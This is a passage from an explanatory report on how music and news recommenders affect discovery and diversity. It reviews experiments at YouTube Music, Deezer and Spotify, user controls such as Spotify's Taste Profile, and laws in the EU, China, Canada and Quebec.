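| More weight for recent days | (−3.33%) | (−0.87%) | +0.91% | −0.27% | (+0.07%) | (0.00%) |
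| Position correction | (+0.37%) | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | (−0.04%) | −0.53% |
| Uncertainty calculated but unused | +5.32% | +1.87% | (+0.29%) | (+0.02%) | (−0.05%) | −0.11% |
| Uncertain items boosted | +7.75% | +3.30% | (+0.01%) | −0.95% | (−0.05%) | −0.94% |
| Uncertain examples weighted in training | +4.33% | (+0.77%) | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% | −0.23% |
| Position correction plus uncertainty weighting | (+2.00%) | −3.41% | +2.92% | +0.90% | −0.43% | −0.48% |

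No change improved every measure. For example, spreading the list across release ages left less room for the existing rule that spreads it across artists, so artist diversity fell. With 48 results in the table, two or three would look significant by chance even if none of the changes worked. The 0.17% rise in artist diversity is a likely candidate, since its interval (0.01% to 0.33%) only just excludes zero. The paper's text leaves out this result and describes the position correction as the only single change that raised artist diversity.

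### How the system cancelled a boost

Listeners saw many more new songs in the first days of the bonus for recent releases, but the increase disappeared within a few days, so a test that ended early would have wrongly suggested success. Engagement with new releases did not rise over the two weeks, and varying the size of the bonus did not help.

Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the reversal to two reactions. The ranking model learned that people often ignored the extra new releases, and lowered its predictions for those releases. The home page also has rules that demote items people have seen too often, and these rules take effect faster than the model learns.

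Suppose a model predicts a score of 0.10 for a new song, and a 50% bonus raises it to 0.15, enough to reach the first screen. Most people scroll past the song, so the model lowers its prediction to 0.067. The bonus now raises the score to only 0.10, and the song returns to its old place even though the bonus is still on.

In this test, the demotion rules probably cancelled more of the bonus than retraining did, because the ranking model also learned from people who never received the bonus. If YouTube Music gave the bonus to everyone, retraining might cancel more of it. But retraining might also help songs that listeners turned out to like, because they would collect enough plays to rank well without the bonus.

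### Removing bias and promoting new music

The position correction did the most for discovery, raising engagement with music people hadn't played before by 4.70% without a detectable loss of engagement on the home page. It also reduced the share of impressions going to the most popular 1% of items and raised the share going to the least-shown fifth by 9.2%. If that fifth had 1% of all impressions to begin with, the increase would bring it only to 1.09%.

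However, seven-day engagement with new releases fell by 3.39%. Popularity bias had given new albums by famous artists extra exposure, and the correction removed some of it. That exposure went to less popular music, mostly music more than a week old.

Correcting for bias can only reinterpret existing evidence. If an obscure song from 2019 has had 5,000 impressions near the bottom of the page, the model can estimate that it would have done better higher up. A song released this morning has no impressions to reinterpret, so even a perfectly unbiased model may give it a low score. To promote new music, a service has to show it before there is good evidence that people will like it. Removing popularity bias may therefore be the wrong first step for engineers who want more new music on a home page.

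The correction has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It changes the whole range of predicted click rates, which other parts of the system rely on. If a rule displays a row of albums only when their predicted click rate exceeds 5%, the same albums may now fall on the other side of the threshold, and engineers have to adjust the rule. Position is also related to quality, because the previous model put the songs it predicted people would like at the top. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that a position correction can therefore discard some real information about taste.

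### How much did uncertainty help?

Boosting uncertain items produced the largest gains for new releases, but much of the gain may not have come from the boost. First-day engagement rose by 7.75% with the boost on, and by 5.32% when the component that calculates uncertainty was present but unused. The boost itself may therefore have added only about 2.4 percentage points, and the wide intervals make even that figure uncertain. The effects on variety are easier to attribute to the boost, because artist diversity fell by 0.95% and repetition by 0.94% with it on, while both hardly changed when the component was unused.

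The team can't fully explain why an unused component helped. Training a model on an extra task can change the representations that all its predictions share, and may also change the balance between its other training objectives. Until someone tests these explanations separately, other services have little reason to expect the same gain.

Weighting uncertain examples in training looks worse in this comparison. Its first-day gain of 4.33% is no larger than the gain from the unused component, and it reduced engagement with novel music and with the home page as a whole. The gain was concentrated on songs released that day, because the extra weight shifts to newer songs once the model has learned about the old ones.

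Exploring items with uncertain predictions also favours music that hardly anyone has played, often new releases. This doesn't necessarily introduce people to music that is new to them. An old Fleetwood Mac song, for example, may be unfamiliar to one listener even though the model has plenty of data about it from everyone else.

When the team combined uncertainty weighting with the position correction, impressions shifted further away from the most popular items. But the first-day gain for new releases was no longer statistically significant, and home page engagement fell. The paper's table reports a 2.92% rise in engagement with novel music, while its text reports 1.85%. The separate effects of the two changes add up to 3.24%, so they seem to have combined almost independently if the table is right, but to have interfered with each other if the text is right. These results are the least certain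 because the combined version ran for only one week.

All these changes affected only how candidates were ranked and served. If an earlier stage never selects a small artist's song from the catalogue, the ranking model cannot recommend it. Changes to candidate selection could therefore have quite different effects.

### A shelf for new albums

Deezer put new releases on a separate shelf, where they don't compete for space with a listener's old favourites. In *Let's Get It Started*, Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues (2024) describe how the service replaced editors' choices on that shelf with personalised recommendations in 2023.

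The shelf, called "New releases for you", shows 12 albums and links to a page with up to 100. It opens with new albums by artists the listener already likes. Deezer used to fill the remaining places with albums editors picked for the listener's favourite genres. Fans of the same genre got the same picks, the lists changed only on Fridays, and most new albums never appeared.

The replacement predicts where an album will sit on Deezer's map of musical taste once the album has a week of listening data. A small neural network makes the prediction from details such as the artist and label, plus any plays and likes from the release day. Deezer then recommends the albums closest to each listener's position and updates the predictions every four hours.

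In A/B tests between March and May 2023, the share of displays that led to a click rose by 6%. Each week the shelf displayed three times as many new albums as the editors' version had, and listeners clicked on 1.5 times as many, so the proportion of displayed albums that got at least one click halved. The figures don't show how evenly the clicks were spread, so a few albums could still have received most of them.

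These results compare software with a small selection made by human editors, so they don't show that personalisation spreads attention more widely than every alternative. The network also uses information about artists and labels, which may favour established ones.

Deezer tested a second version that sometimes tried less popular but promising albums to learn about them. It performed no better in clicks or in the number of albums displayed. Briand and colleagues suggest this may have been because albums by familiar artists still occupied the most visible places, and because each album left the system after seven days, which gave the software little time to learn. They had got better results with a similar method for playlists, which don't expire so quickly.

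### Giving listeners a reason

Recommendations of unfamiliar music may also fail because listeners see no reason to try them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, tested this on a YouTube Music shelf that recommends songs people haven't played. The control version gave each song a stock phrase, such as "For fans of" a familiar artist. It left out any song that wasn't close enough to something the listener knew for a phrase to apply. This limited how far the recommendations could differ from past listening.

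In the new version, a large language model read a listener's complete history, divided it into groups of similar music and suggested unfamiliar artists for each group, with a short reason for every suggestion. Over two weeks, engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43% (95% confidence interval 16.93% to 27.93%), and a measure of discovery rose by 8.07% (0.90% to 15.24%).

The team removed the additional artists and the written reasons separately to find out which had made the difference. Removing the reasons reduced engagement with the shelf about as much as removing the whole system, while removing the artists did not change it. The discovery measure fell somewhat in both cases. This supports the idea that the gap between the new music people say they want and the new music they play depends partly on presentation.

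The 22.43% applies to one shelf on the home page. Some of those plays may have replaced plays elsewhere on the page, where listeners might have found equally unfamiliar songs. The test also didn't measure whether people's listening became more varied.

Language models sometimes invent musicians. The YouTube Music team found convincing but non-existent names in both English and Khmer. The team now accepts only artists who appear in Google's database of real people and things, which could also exclude real musicians who aren't yet listed.

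### Spotify's estimates from past data

Two of Spotify's most relevant studies did not change what listeners heard. One, *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018), used logged behaviour to estimate how satisfied listeners would be if playlists were chosen partly for fairness to artists. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, the data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists.

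Few playlists scored highly on both relevance and fairness. Choosing playlists only for fairness reduced estimated satisfaction by 35%, but giving fairness up to 20% of the weight caused no significant loss. Suppose one playlist scores 0.80 for relevance and 0.20 for fairness, and another scores 0.75 and 0.60. With a 20% weight on fairness, the first scores 0.68 overall and the second 0.72, so the service picks the second, which is much fairer and only slightly less relevant. Results were better still when the weighting depended on how receptive each listener was to fairer playlists.

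Using past data to estimate how people would react assumes that they will react the same way after the service changes its policy. On YouTube Music, the bonus for recent releases worked for only a few days, which such an estimate could not have revealed.

Hansen (2021), in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, reports a study with Spotify researchers on moving listening towards less popular music. The study used two months of sessions from a million people. The team first compared four ranking methods designed only to avoid skips. The three neural methods predicted plays better than a simple measure of similarity, but recommended songs that were 4% to 5% more popular.

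The researchers then tested several ways of adding variety. The most successful was reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward for each song was

R = r · (1 + α · d) − 0.1

where r is 1 if the listener played the song and 0 if they skipped it, d is the song's diversity score, and α sets how much diversity matters. Because r multiplies d, an obscure song earns no bonus if the listener skips it. Suppose a hit has a d of 0, an obscure song has a d of 1, and α is 0.3. The obscure song is then the better choice as long as its chance of being played is at least 77% of the hit's.

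The table shows results with the strongest settings reported for three methods. Each is relative to reinforcement learning without a diversity bonus.

| Method | Popularity of songs | Songs played without skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a diversity bonus | −16.1% | −1.5% |
| Diversity bonus added to each song's score | −16.6% | −2.2% |
| Random alternation between relevant and diverse songs | −22.3% | −4.0% |

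A service could apparently recommend much less popular songs while losing few plays. But the software could only choose among songs Spotify had already recommended in the same session. The researchers also assumed that a song's position would not affect whether people played or skipped it. Listeners might grow impatient after three unfamiliar songs in a row, and they might react differently to songs Spotify had never considered suitable for them.

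A loss of 1.5% could also mean a drop in listener satisfaction several times larger on the live service, if losses are magnified in the same way as gains. According to the study, gains of 2% to 3% in offline measures had led to gains of over 10% to 15% in important measures of satisfaction in earlier A/B tests.

Some evidence suggests that listeners don't mind less popular recommendations. In a user study outside any live service, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues found that neither of two remedies for popularity bias reduced satisfaction with recommended music. One remedy made the lists less familiar, which gave people a stronger sense of discovery and could eventually make them more satisfied. However, rating a list is a smaller commitment than using it for months.

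### Spotify's home page experiments

Spotify has tested calibration on live users, but only for the balance between music and podcasts. Calibration normally matches recommendations to the mix a person has played in the past. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the target mix varies with circumstances such as the time of day and the device. Someone who plays news podcasts on the way to work and music in the evening would then get a different home page at each time.

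The software learns which mix makes a person most likely to play something. In 1.5% of cases it tries another mix at random. When the team allowed any mix, the pages often differed too much from what people wanted, so the team limited the random mixes to a range centred on each person's past behaviour. This wastes fewer recommendations but makes the system slow to detect that someone would enjoy a completely different mix.

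In an A/B test, the share of displayed podcasts that people played rose by 36.6%, and the share for music and podcasts together rose by 3.93%. Total listening time rose by 1.28%. Spotify had introduced the system by March 2025.

The control group already had recommendations calibrated to each person's previous 90 days. The experiment therefore shows that a flexible target worked better than a fixed one, but not how calibration compares with no calibration. It also does not show whether anyone's music became more varied, since a listener could get more podcasts and still hear the same songs. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their system optimises only for short-term engagement.

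*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy aimed more directly at discovery. Its system, GLIDE, is a small language model that suggests podcast episodes. It looks for shows that the person has played for less than ten minutes in the past 28 days, and Spotify can request either shows the person has played before or completely new ones.

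To weaken the feedback loop, the team limited how many training examples any one episode could supply, drew examples from several parts of the app, and gave more weight to plays that began with a random or exploratory recommendation. Popularity still has some influence, because GLIDE identifies each episode by a short code, and when several very similar episodes share a code, Spotify picks the most popular one.

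Spotify then ran a 21-day test with active podcast listeners in English-speaking markets, adding GLIDE's suggestions to the existing candidates. Plays of shows outside people's current habits rose by 5.4% per user, and plays of shows they had never heard before by 14.3%. The team found no loss of overall engagement or satisfaction.

A recommender can lead people to new shows without leading them to new subjects. In Spotify's 2019 experiment, personalisation led more people to try podcasts, but those who listened heard a narrower range of categories. D'Amico and colleagues don't report the range of categories for GLIDE.

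GLIDE's development also shows how accuracy scores can mislead. In one round of tests on past data, the version that best predicted people's plays did so partly by recommending more popular episodes. Human evaluators and a language model judge preferred another version, whose suggestions suited people's interests better.

### What companies publish

Most published tests report engagement. In a typical example, *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) describes a two-week test on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese service, in which listening time per session rose by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts. Either broader recommendations or more repetition of the same hits could have caused these increases.

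Some companies publish separate results for new or less popular content. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) reports that listening hours for tracks released in the past 30 days rose by 3.05% in a test on a large music service. *Cold-Starting Podcast Ads and Promotions with Multi-Task Learning on Spotify* (2026) groups podcasts by their previous listening hours. A new model for promoting podcasts raised the share of impressions that led to a play by about 7% for the most popular group and by up to 60% for one of the least popular. Breakdowns like this show who benefits from a change, and other services could publish them for small artists.

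The published results of the live tests at YouTube Music and Deezer, and of Spotify's tests of calibration and GLIDE, aren't broken down by artist gender or country. Spotify says it uses algorithmic assessments to support its goals for equity and safety, so it may know more than it publishes. General measures of diversity can't replace a breakdown by gender or country. If a home page goes from 100 artists, 20 of them women, to 101 artists, 19 of them women, artist diversity rises although the number of women falls.

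Companies also tend to publish relative changes. YouTube Music's 4.70% rise in engagement with novel music could be an increase from 10% to 10.47% of plays, or from 40% to 41.88%. Hansen's team multiplied some of its basic figures by an undisclosed factor to protect sensitive information. Outsiders can therefore compare two versions of a service but not judge how varied its recommendations were in the first place.

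Published tests are too short to show whether people's tastes change over the years, or whether an artist who gains exposure builds a lasting audience. YouTube Music's tests lasted one or two weeks, and GLIDE's lasted three. Netflix kept a small random group on the old version for 60 days. A service could learn more by doing this for a year, but it would have to maintain two systems and withhold any improvement from that group.

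Unpublished failed tests are the hardest omission to assess. If a company tests 40 useless changes, about one will show a statistically significant gain by chance, and a paper about that one alone would look convincing. YouTube Music's fading bonus and Deezer's unsuccessful attempt at exploration are therefore valuable exceptions, but both were reported alongside successful changes. A remedy that fails on its own may never be published.

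## User controls and legal requirements

In the live tests, engineers decided how varied the recommendations should be. Some services now let listeners adjust the mix themselves, and several governments have passed laws that give users a choice or give local music more prominence.

### Asking Spotify for something else

Spotify's listeners used to influence recommendations mainly through what they played, skipped and saved. Taste Profile, which Spotify announced in March 2026, also lets them read a summary of the taste the service has inferred and ask for changes. After a trial in New Zealand, the company extended it to the United States in September, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). Only paying subscribers aged 18 or over can use it, and their requests affect only the Home feed.

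The summary in Spotify's Taste Profile covers music, podcasts and audiobooks. Below it, listeners can type requests in ordinary words, such as more contemporary jazz or less of what they played heavily last month. Changes usually appear within a few hours, and listeners can edit or delete their notes. The title of The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) overstates this control, because notes guide the software but can't set rules such as "never show".

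Spotify lets free and paying users worldwide exclude a song or playlist from their profile, which reduces the effect of past and future plays on their recommendations. This helps, for example, a parent whose account is full of nursery rhymes. Its chatbot, Talk to Spotify, takes spoken or typed requests, but *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the trial version is only for adult, English-language subscribers in the United States, Ireland and Sweden.

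A language model writes the Taste Profile summary from data on plays, follows, hidden items and listening times (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, *Textual User Taste*, 2026). It receives the listener's note separately, so it can distinguish stated wishes from habits. Spotify also describes each listener with a vector, which is calculated from their behaviour and which they can't read. The two descriptions differ a good deal. On average, the five users most similar to a listener by text and the five most similar by vector had fewer than one user in common. The vector was also better at predicting what people would play. A listener who corrects the summary therefore corrects only the less predictive of the two descriptions.

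Fazelnia and colleagues tested whether text requests steer recommendations as intended. Across eight genres and moods, requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%. Requests such as "no electronic music" moved recommendations towards electronic music, because the software that turned the text into numbers captured the genre but not the "no". This was a controlled test of a simplified recommender, and the live service may handle refusals separately. If it doesn't, the feature will fail the listeners who most need it, since someone bored by over-personalised recommendations is likely to ask for less of something.

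The Spotify team says it is too early to measure how much listeners benefit in the long term. It is also unknown whether Taste Profile makes listening more varied. A jazz fan who asks for more jazz, for example, may end up with a narrower feed.

### Sliders on a news recommender

An experiment on political news better shows what people do with such controls. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 102 American voters into two equal groups in late 2021. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. One group also saw what the system had inferred about their politics and interests on 11 topics, and could correct it with sliders.

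The researchers measured the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person before and after the session. Each article had one of five ratings, from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). Extremeness is the average distance of the ratings from zero, so it runs from 0 to 2. Diversity is the entropy of the articles' distribution across the five ratings, divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. The table divides participants into thirds by their starting value on each measure. Two of the extremeness figures for people without sliders are calculated from the paper's other figures.

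| Starting value | Extremeness, sliders | Extremeness, no sliders | Diversity, sliders | Diversity, no sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Highest third | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People with sliders who started with moderately or very extreme articles moved to milder ones, while those who started with the mildest articles moved to slightly more extreme ones. The shift towards more extreme articles could easily be chance (p = 0.20), although the difference from the group without sliders was less likely to be (p = 0.034). The team expected effects in both directions but used one-sided tests to compare the groups. A two-sided test would double the p-value of 0.034 to 0.068, so the evidence that sliders led people to more extreme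 articles is weak.

The sliders probably didn't cause the fall in diversity, which was just as large among people without them. Both groups were training the system with their votes, and its recommendations became less diverse as it learned. The paper's abstract instead presents lower diversity as a trade-off for moving to the centre. Such a move can reduce diversity, because a list with equal numbers of strongly liberal and strongly conservative articles has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43, while a list of only centrist articles scores 0 on both.

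The evidence on awareness is also less direct than it seems. After an hour with the sliders, people agreed about as strongly as those without them that they had seen diverse political views. Many people without sliders lowered their rating only after a chart of the articles they had been shown made them aware of how narrow the selection was. People with sliders did feel better informed about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less.

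The system opened the slider page automatically after every five articles. On Spotify, a listener has to tap their profile picture and find Taste Profile, which may mean that far fewer people use it. The experiment can't show how many people would look for such a page on their own.

### The European Union: explanations and an alternative

The table shows which harm each of the main laws addresses, and whom it covers.

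| Law | Main harm addressed | Services covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Hidden influence | Online platforms, except small firms |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Hidden influence and individual narrowing | The largest platforms and search engines |
| China's algorithm provisions | Hidden influence and individual narrowing | Online services in mainland China that use recommendation algorithms |
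| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Under-exposed local artists | Streaming services under the federal broadcasting regulator |
| Quebec's discoverability act | Under-exposed French-language work | Audio and video platforms, and makers of connected devices |

The Digital Services Act took full effect on 17 February 2024 (Pinsent Masons, *Recommender systems*), and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options for changing them (DSA Observatory, *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*). If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily.

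Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out that platforms don't have to list every parameter or disclose how much weight each one has. A user may therefore learn that skips matter without learning whether one skip cancels out two full plays or twenty. Users can tell from this that personalisation takes place, but not whether it narrows the range of what they are recommended.

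Article 38 goes further and requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's first list of these platforms, in April 2023, included YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram but not Spotify, the best-known music service.

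Recommendations made without profiling aren't necessarily varied. The easiest recommender of this kind to build for music is a popularity chart, and in the Netflix model a chart concentrated viewing on the biggest hits. Article 38 could therefore help a listener leave a filter bubble while making popularity bias worse. Even the charts in Spotify's podcast experiment would probably count as profiling, because they used each person's age and gender to predict what they would like.

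Most of the evidence on how much people use user controls, and what effect the controls have, is indirect. About a quarter of the American participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using its chronological feed, so some people choose an unpersonalised version. On Facebook, a chronological feed did not change the ratio of like-minded to opposing content.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from the design of their recommenders, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. This duty could cover harms that no individual user can see, such as unequal exposure for different groups of creators. But platforms assess their own recommenders and choose the measures themselves.

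### China and "information cocoons"

China regulates the same harms more directly. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must tell users the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms, and must offer either a version that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the labels the system attaches to them. Unlike Article 38, these duties don't depend on a platform's size, so they also apply to music apps such as NetEase Cloud Music.

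From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies ran a campaign against "information cocoons", the usual Chinese term for something like a filter bubble. In a notice, they told platforms to make recommendations more varied, to avoid encouraging compulsive use by pushing very similar content, and to provide proper "not interested" buttons.

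Enforcing a ban on very similar content requires a measure of similarity, and platforms can choose one that suits them. For example, fifty pop songs by fifty artists are varied by artist but not by genre. To judge the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare what the same kinds of users saw before and after it, using a measure the platforms didn't choose.

### Canada and Quebec: making local music easier to find

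The Canadian laws address artists' exposure by trying to change what services offer or promote. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the federal regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on how services showcase Canadian work, but doesn't let it require a specific algorithm. The CRTC has also tried to make large streaming services pay levies, which can fund albums but can't make a recommender suggest them. The levies were still in dispute in October 2026, when the Bloc Québécois, a federal party, prepared a motion calling for them and for $600 million promised to artists (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Le Bloc réclame les 600 M$ promis aux artistes*).

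Quebec's own law applies directly to recommendations. The legislature passed it unanimously in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). The law, *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025), defines discoverability as being available online and easy to find, particularly for "a person not searching for it". The government may set the amount or proportion of French-language content that a platform must offer and impose requirements on how the platform recommends, promotes or displays that content.

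A company that disobeys an order from the culture minister may have to pay a penalty of $15,000 a day until it complies. Prosecution can bring fines of up to $300,000, or $900,000 for repeat offenders. A platform can instead negotiate substitute measures for up to four years, if they achieve the Act's aims at least as well. These may include payments to a cultural fund, so a platform might pay without changing its recommendations much.

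The Act left its starting date, the quotas and the definition of French-language content to the government. The size of the quota was an election issue in September 2026, when the Parti Québécois proposed 30% for large platforms (Plante, 2026, *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*).

The effect of a 30% quota for French-language songs depends on whether it applies to the catalogue or to recommendations. In a catalogue of 50 million songs, it would require 15 million French-language songs, but a service could meet the quota without recommending any of them. Suppose instead that the quota applies to recommendations, and that a listener plays 90% of the English songs the service suggests but only 30% of the French ones.

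| French songs per 100 suggestions | French songs played | All songs played | French share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 84 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% |

Plays of French songs triple, but the listener skips 28 songs instead of 16. A service could reduce the skips by filling the quota with the most popular French songs, but that would not help lesser-known artists. Those hits might not come from Quebec either, because the Act aims to promote French-language work "from Québec or elsewhere in the world". A Parisian rap star's songs could count towards the quota, while those of a Montreal band that sings in English would not. As with the measurements of country bias, which artists count as local depends on how they are labelled.

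It is too early for evidence of the law's effect. The minister must report at least every three years on how much French-language content platforms offer and people consume, using data that the platforms have to supply. The public has no right to see what the platforms supply, so outside researchers may be unable to check the analysis. A study by Quebec's French-language commissioner could give them a starting point. Cyr (2026), in *Écoute musicale en ligne*, says it covers the place of French and of national artists in what people listen to in Quebec, Canada and 24 countries.

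### Recommenders with editorial aims

Commercial services usually judge a recommendation by how one person responds to it. Public broadcasters such as the BBC also try to serve minorities and to give people from different backgrounds some shared experiences. Supporters of public-service recommendation want to build these aims into software. They argue that millions of individually successful recommendations can unintentionally leave a population with little music in common.

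A service that gives 10% of its recommendations to Indigenous artists could send them all to the tenth of listeners who already play such music, or it could make them one in ten of every listener's recommendations. Both policies give the artists the same total exposure and would score the same on most fairness measures. Only the second introduces the music to people who don't know it, although they will probably skip it more often.

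Evidence from radio offers some support for editorial aims. The French public stations France Musique and FIP repeated songs less than Deezer's subscribers did, whereas Deezer's own editors tended to choose popular artists. Human selection alone therefore doesn't ensure variety, and the stations' public mandate for it may explain the difference. But people who tune in to an eclectic station have chosen it, and others might not welcome the same selection on their Home feed.

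The main objection to any required mix is that it replaces the listener's taste with a regulator's. A metal fan who gets three folk songs in every ten gets a worse service, and no formula can show that three is the right number. Another danger is that a state with the power to require variety can also decide which content people should see more of. China's provisions, for example, also require platforms to uphold "mainstream values".

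Supporters of quotas can reply that no mix of recommendations is neutral. A service that maximises engagement has also chosen a target, and the plays it learns from partly result from its earlier recommendations. This weakens the claim that the current mix is simply what listeners want, but it doesn't justify any particular quota.

A less intrusive rule would require services to offer a public-service recommender as one option among several. This would suit listeners who feel stuck, since they can judge whether it helps. It would help under-exposed artists much less, because the listeners most likely to choose it already look for unfamiliar music.
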